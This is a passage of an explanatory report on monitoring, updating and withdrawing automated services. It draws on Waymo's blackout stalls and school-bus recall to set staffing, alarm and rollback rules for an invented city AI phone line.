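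Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, disputed that the power outage was unusual, telling Axios that "California loses power all the time." Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor handling of the queue of requests to remote staff may have lengthened the delays. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff would have had to free particular cars first, and a system that treats each request separately wouldn't identify those cars. Smith presents this as speculation, and Waymo has not published enough about its queue to confirm it or rule it out.

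Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also tell its cars that a region has lost power, so they no longer need to ask at each junction (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company apologised for its poor communication with the city and said it had given hotline staff more training. It declined to tell the city when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

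These changes address dark traffic lights, but many cars can also stop at once for other reasons. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, robotaxis ran out of charge in San Francisco's gridlock, and crews took hours to clear them (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Waymo had already cut back its service when floods stranded some of its cars in November 2026, and that reduction was closer to what Koopman had asked for. It also consulted city emergency managers about when to resume, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026).

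### How referrals multiply

The invented phone line could overload its staff in the same way. On an ordinary day, the AI refers 5% of its 1,644 calls to a person. In a storm, calls rise fivefold, and the AI refers 25% of them because callers are upset and the connections are bad.

| | Calls a day | Share referred | Referrals a day | Referrals an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,644 | 5% | 82 | 3.4 |
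| Storm | 8,220 | 25% | 2,055 | 86 |

Referrals rise 25-fold because the two increases multiply. If each referral takes three minutes and calls arrive at random, one person can handle the ordinary day's referrals with an average wait of about 40 seconds. A manager who planned only for five times as many calls would put two people on duty, but keeping the average wait at about 40 seconds during the storm would take six.

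Three people can take 60 referrals an hour between them, so the queue grows by 26 callers every hour. After four hours about 100 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait over an hour and a half. Some will hang up and ring again, which adds more calls.

The pilot would not have revealed this problem. At 100 calls a day, the same storm would produce 125 referrals, which one person could handle in a little over six hours.

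### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to **plan capacity for the worst day**. Keeping six people on duty around the clock instead of one would take 43,800 extra hours a year. Calling in five more for three storm days would take only 360, plus a payment for being on call. But if they need half an hour to start, about 33 callers will be waiting by then, so the city should call them in when a storm is forecast or referrals start to climb, even though some call-outs will be unnecessary.

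**Limiting referrals** keeps the queue from growing too long but leaves more decisions to the AI. If the city capped referrals at 1,000 on the storm day, the AI would have to route the other 1,055 calls itself, and misrouting a fifth of them would add about 211 errors. Waymo made a similar trade-off when it let cars cross dark junctions without asking first. Urgent calls should be exempt from the cap and go to the front of the queue, since waiting does them the most harm.

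Growing in stages works only if each test covers the load of the next stage. Before the AI goes from 25% of calls to all of them, the city should play recorded storm calls to it at the full rate and have staff take the resulting referrals. It should also review every rule left over from the pilot. Waymo already expands through closed-course trials and phased road tests, but it had kept a confirmation rule written for a small fleet after the fleet had grown. However, if the AI misroutes 1.5% of calls and the staff 2%, each month of delay at 25% means about 190 more misrouted calls than a full handover would.

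**Using different models** limits the damage from a fault that only one of them has. If two AIs each took half the calls, the refuse-collection fault would misroute about 164 calls a day instead of 329. The city would have to pay for and test both, and if the second AI misrouted 3% of calls instead of 2%, it would add 3,000 misroutings a year. Because models share many mistakes, a keypad menu or a few clerks may add more variety than another language model.

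**Tightening the target as use grows** is harder to get right. Holding fifty cities to a combined 30 dangerous misroutings a year would require a rate of one in a million calls. Like any strict fixed limit, this requirement could keep out an AI that is safer than the staff it would replace. Regulators should not demand a lower rate just because more people use the system.

Wider use gives two reasons to tighten the limit on failures. First, each fix takes less engineering time per person protected. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous misrouting a year in each city and takes 1,000 hours to fix. One city might reasonably leave it alone, but across fifty cities the fix takes only 20 hours for each misrouting prevented in the first year. Second, stricter limits become testable. Fifty cities can show a failure rate below one in a million with about five weeks of failure-free traffic, where one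 city would need five years.

The city should also limit the harm a single fault can do, for example by having the AI stop taking a type of call once a fault has misrouted 100 of them. A yearly average can't provide this protection. Because no city can see how widely its supplier's model is used, the contract should require the supplier to report faults found elsewhere.

### Should large fleets need extra permits?

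After the blackout, Koopman and Cummings proposed additional permit requirements for companies with robotaxi fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Companies would have to show that they could handle a large-scale failure. San Francisco asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. A rideshare driver quoted by Axios instead wanted to cap self-driving cars at 5% of California's rideshare vehicles.

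Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules, because its cars had handled most dark signals and it had already made improvements. It also opposed requiring companies to file a new declaration with the regulator whenever they change their operating conditions in ways that affect their passenger-safety plans, arguing that established companies already have experience on the road.

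That experience is good evidence of how one car drives, but weaker evidence of how a larger fleet will cope with an emergency. Waymo says its confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages. San Francisco also reported trouble getting through on the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, and voluntary efforts by both sides had not fixed the problem by the December blackout. The city says companies cooperate best when a permit decision is pending, which supports making the exercises a condition of expansion.

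Other objections to a fixed threshold are stronger. Two hundred cars could block a small town more thoroughly than a thousand could block San Francisco, and a company might stop at 999 cars to avoid a rule that starts at 1,000. Several small fleets that run the same software could fail together without any of them reaching the threshold. Slow permits would also delay a safety benefit, because Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The 5% cap would hold back that benefit every day to reduce the harm on a few days a year.

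A regulator could avoid most of these problems by requiring a drill before each large expansion instead of setting a maximum number of cars. The company would have to clear a set share of its planned fleet from a district within, say, 30 minutes, with the traffic lights out and half its remote staff unreachable. If it passed, it could expand immediately. A failed drill would reveal the weakness before it held up an ambulance crew in a real emergency.

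## Monitoring, updates and withdrawal

A trial or drill tests the system as it was that day. The callers, offices and software change afterwards, so the city has to keep measuring the failure rate and decide in advance what it will do if the rate rises.

### Records that can produce a rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of opportunities to fail as well as the number of failures. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses, it asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). This is a better measure of exposure than mileage, because a car can drive a long way without meeting a bus. For each incident, NHTSA also requested the exact software version, the time and place, any injuries, whether the car was within its operating conditions, and how Waymo had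 learned of the incident.

That last question matters because looking harder can raise a count even if nothing else has changed. In Austin, cameras mounted on the buses recorded the violations, according to Education Week (2026). A school district without cameras would probably have counted fewer.

The invented phone line could keep a similar record:

| What to record | On the phone line | Reason |
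|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Every call, including those that went well | Turns counts into rates |
| Failure | The right office, the office chosen and who noticed the error | Separates more errors from more checking |
| Severity | Minutes lost, and whether anyone was in danger | Keeps a gas leak from counting the same as a parking permit |
| Software version | Model, prompt and date of the directory | Links a change in the rate to an update |
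| Conditions | Language, line quality, weather and number of callers waiting | Separates a bad update from a bad storm |

The city has to label all calls this way, not just the failures. If the AI misroutes 1.5% of calls on ordinary days and 12% on storm days, an update installed the night before a storm will seem to have raised the error rate eightfold. The city can tell that the storm was the cause only if it knows how many storm calls each version handled.

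Pan and colleagues recommend treating every retraining or change of policy as a repair, and comparing the failure rate before and after it.

### Disengagements from 2017 to 2019

A trend in errors can mislead unless the count is divided by how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements that Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019, and dividing by mileage reversed the ranking of Waymo and Zoox. Similarly, if the city's AI goes from handling a quarter of the calls to handling all of them, its errors will quadruple even if it is no worse.

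For each company, the researchers fitted a steady monthly change in the rate:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven that month × starting rate × (monthly factor)ᵗ

A factor below 1 means improvement. The ranges below are 95% intervals calculated from the published estimates and standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Monthly change in the rate per mile | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
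| Waymo | 224 | 2% fall | 5% fall to 1% rise |
| Cruise | 154 | 7% fall | 9% fall to 5% fall |
| Pony AI | 43 | 14% fall | 20% fall to 6% fall |
| Zoox | 58 | 1% rise | 4% fall to 5% rise |

A fall of 2% a month in Waymo's disengagements adds up to nearly 40% over two years. The usual model for counts assumes that events are independent, which makes the variance of a monthly count equal to its average. Waymo's counts had about twice that variance, perhaps because disengagements came in clusters or because the cars changed routes, and this makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Waymo's improvement was statistically borderline before this correction and well within what chance could produce after it. Pan and colleagues conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring rather than report progress.

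Waymo may have improved despite this result. It already had the lowest rate of the four, and a small improvement is hard to detect. Cruise's clear improvement is weak evidence of safety, since easier routes could also have lowered its rate. In October 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

### An alarm for the phone line

Looking back over two years is too slow for a city that wants to know this week whether its AI has got worse. The statistician E. S. Page proposed a running test in 1954, now called the cumulative sum or CUSUM. Suppose reviewers check 100 random calls a day, which takes five hours. They keep a score that starts at zero:

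- Each misrouted call adds 34 points.
- Each correctly routed call subtracts 1 point, but the score never goes below zero.

At the normal rate of 2%, a day's calls change the score by 2 × 34 − 98, or −30, so it stays near zero. If the rate doubles to 4%, the score rises by about 40 a day until it reaches a level that sets off the alarm. The city chooses that level. These are approximate averages:

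| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Delay if the rate rises to 3% | Delay if it rises to 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 2 months | 8 days | 3½ days |
| 245 | 8½ months | 15 days | 5 days |
| 350 | 6 years | 27 days | 8 days |

While the rate is 4%, the AI misroutes about 33 more callers a day than usual. Setting the alarm at 245 instead of 350 would detect the rise two to three days earlier and prevent about 86 misrouted calls. At ten minutes each, that would save callers 14 hours. The lower level also causes about 1.2 more false alarms a year, and if each takes eight hours to investigate, the city spends about 10 hours a year on them. The lower level is therefore worth having if the city expects the rate to double in most years.

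The calculation assumes independent errors. If the AI's errors cluster, as Waymo's disengagements seem to have done, false alarms will be more frequent, so the city should first test the rule on its records from past months. It should also base the points on the AI's usual error rate, because an AI that normally misroutes 1.5% could worsen to 2% without setting off an alarm designed for 2%.

Dangerous misroutings are too rare for this kind of test to work quickly. The city's limit of 30 a year averages 2.5 a month. An alarm set to go off at six in a month would give a false alarm about once every two years. If the rate doubled, the alarm would take two or three months to go off, after about 13 dangerous misroutings. The city should investigate each one as it happens and keep the monthly alarm as a backup.

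### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo's monitoring caught the school-bus problem, which a software update had caused. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars had long included features to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus and drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

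Most cars received the release in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule. Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. The company decided on 2 December to issue a recall and filed it on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. It reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

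*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter dated 20 November from the school district in Austin, Texas (Austin ISD), counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. The district argued that Waymo's updates weren't working, because five violations had come after the company's assurance of 5 November. That was weak evidence, since some cars didn't get the correction until 17 November. A violation by a car that had received it would be much stronger evidence.

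Such evidence soon followed, with Austin issuing its 20th citation on 1 December, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). The total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The Independent quotes Waymo as claiming "material improvement" since the update, but the Austin counts can't confirm or refute this. Excluding three weeks of holidays, there were about five school weeks between the letter and mid-January. The old rate would have produced between seven and eight violations in that time, and the district counted five. Even if the rate hadn't changed, there would be five or fewer violations about a quarter of the time.

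One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigator. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November correction had addressed the earlier cause of cars moving off, but it couldn't prevent a person from giving the wrong answer. A company checking a fix should therefore count every recurrence of the harm, not only those with the cause it repaired.

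Five human drivers passed the same bus. Waymo says it looked at how often people do this before deciding on the recall, but its report doesn't give the figures, so outsiders can't compare the rate for human drivers with the rate for Waymo's vehicles.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a new one, called a recall query, into 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, and that opening a query does not mean the agency has found that the fix failed.

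The correction didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months, while the corrected software had been on the road for almost a year, so most incidents could fall in the longer period even if the rate had dropped. The number of buses the cars encountered before and after the correction would show whether it had, and NHTSA requested that figure in December 2025. Waymo told reporters it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

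### What to retest after an update

Developers need to retest whatever an update affects, but it is hard to know what that includes. After Waymo changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do, the school-bus defect appeared in an older feature that had not caused this problem before.

The city can get round this by letting the results show what has changed. It runs the old and new versions on the same 50,000 recorded calls, about a month's traffic. Suppose they choose different offices for 500 calls. Reviewers can check those in 25 hours:

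| Calls on which the versions differ | Number |
|---|---|
| Only the new version is right | 250 |
| Only the old version is right | 150 |
| Both are wrong | 100 |

The new version makes 100 fewer errors overall, which lowers the error rate by 0.2 percentage points. But it also makes 150 errors that the old one didn't, and the reviewers should check what these have in common. If 20 of them involve callers who smell gas, the city should reject the update despite the lower error rate.

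Which other tests are needed depends on the change. A new phone number for one office needs only a test call. A rewritten prompt needs the comparison above and the urgent recordings, while a new model also needs the repeated attempts and a period of silent running. Every test should include past failures and situations that resemble them. Rivers reports that, besides closed freeway lanes, Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Nobody has shown that this fault and the school-bus fault share a cause, but a test of when a stopped car may move off again would cover both.

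Recordings can't replace all the evidence from live use. The test for dangerous misroutings takes at least five weeks of live traffic, and a vendor that updates the AI every month would replace each version before the test could finish. The city could accept ordinary updates four times a year and count part of the old version's record towards the new one, counting less of it the more the two versions differ.

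Urgent fixes can't wait for the next quarter, but releasing them in stages is still safer because a fault in the fix will affect only the first users to receive it. The drawback is that everyone still on the old version remains exposed to the original defect. In Waymo's case, related citations continued until 14 November, nine days after the rollout began.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device, so that it doesn't have to review every later update. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency issued guidance for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, including the pass marks, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application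 as long as it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan still needs the agency's review.

The law also limits the gradual decline that can occur when each new device only has to match the last. A company seeking clearance by comparing a new device with an existing one must use the version the regulator cleared, not a version changed later under a plan.

This arrangement suits routine retraining, because patients get improvements sooner and the manufacturer can't choose the pass mark after seeing the results. It protects less well against unforeseen side effects. For example, better prediction of other road users would have looked like a sensible planned change, but the release that made cars drive past school buses could have passed a protocol that tested only prediction. The plan therefore needs a test of the whole system and monitoring after each release.

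The UN's new rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to monitor and report on vehicles throughout their service life and to fit them with data storage for automated driving, according to Connected Automated Driving.

### When the supplier changes the model

A city that rents a model may not know that an update has happened. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to work through the problem step by step when told to. A customer whose software relied on that instruction would have got worse results without changing anything.

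Many suppliers offer dated model versions that they promise not to change. The city should use one of these instead of a name that always points to the latest model. It still needs daily test calls, because the supplier can change its safety filters or servers. In 2025, routing faults at Anthropic made answers worse without any change to the model.

Suppliers also retire old versions. Testing a replacement takes about a month of silent running and five weeks of live calls, so the contract should require the supplier to keep both versions available for at least three months. If the supplier won't agree, the city could run a downloadable model on its own computers. Nobody could then change the model without the city's knowledge, but the city would have to maintain the computers and fix security problems itself.

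### Rules for withdrawal

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads for about eight hours on school days until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. According to Community Impact, the district said Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused to cease operations".

Waymo had a reasonable argument for continuing to operate, because its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and some of the people driving in their place would also have illegally passed school buses. But it could have offered a narrower restriction, such as keeping cars away from bus routes at those hours. It did restrict its operations after the flood and construction-zone failures. Because Waymo had published no rate of violations per bus encountered, the district could not check its judgement.

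A rule written before the service began would have settled who could stop it and on what evidence. The invented city might adopt these:

| Trigger | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of a dangerous misrouting is still unknown after a day | Staff take all calls of that kind | Supervisor on duty |
| The misrouting score reaches 245 | Engineers restore the previous version if there was a recent update; otherwise staff take the worst-affected subjects | Manager of the line |
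| Six dangerous misroutings in a month | Staff and the keypad menu take every call | Supervisor on duty |
| The supplier retires the tested version before the city has tested its replacement | The second supplier's tested model takes over, or staff do | Manager of the line |

Neither the supplier nor a manager whose bonus depends on the savings should make any of these decisions. Stopping should be easier than restarting. One supervisor can take the AI off the line, but engineers can restart it, at 1% of traffic, only after they have found the cause and tested the fix on the calls that went wrong. A mistaken stop does little harm while there are enough clerks. If the AI misroutes 1.5% of calls and staff misroute 2%, a day without it adds about eight misroutings.

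Going back to the previous version is the quickest remedy, so engineers should keep it ready to run with an up-to-date directory. If the previous version has the same fault, calls have to go back to people, starting with urgent ones, while the keypad menu handles any calls they can't take.

The city can reduce its staff in steps once the AI has passed its trial, stayed within its limit on dangerous misroutings and worked through a storm. It should make the last reduction only after a major update has succeeded. The remaining staff need to take calls regularly to stay in practice.

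If each clerk costs $60,000 a year, keeping all 20 would cost $1.2 million a year and cancel the savings from the AI. Keeping ten would cost $600,000, but the city needs about six anyway to have one person on duty day and night for referrals and urgent calls. The other four would add $240,000 a year.

If the city had to withdraw the AI for six months while it hired and trained new clerks, the four clerks it had kept could take 60,000 calls that would otherwise go to the keypad menu. If the menu misroutes 15% of calls and clerks misroute 2%, they would prevent 7,800 misroutings. Keeping them would cost about $31 per misrouting prevented if withdrawal is certain, and about $310 if it has a one in ten chance of happening. Since an ordinary misrouting wastes ten minutes, the four posts aren't worth keeping for a long withdrawal alone, but they may be worth keeping because the same people also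 cover outages and storms. If they aren't, the city could pay former clerks a small retainer or arrange for a neighbouring city to help, as long as it rehearses the arrangement and the neighbour doesn't depend on the same AI.
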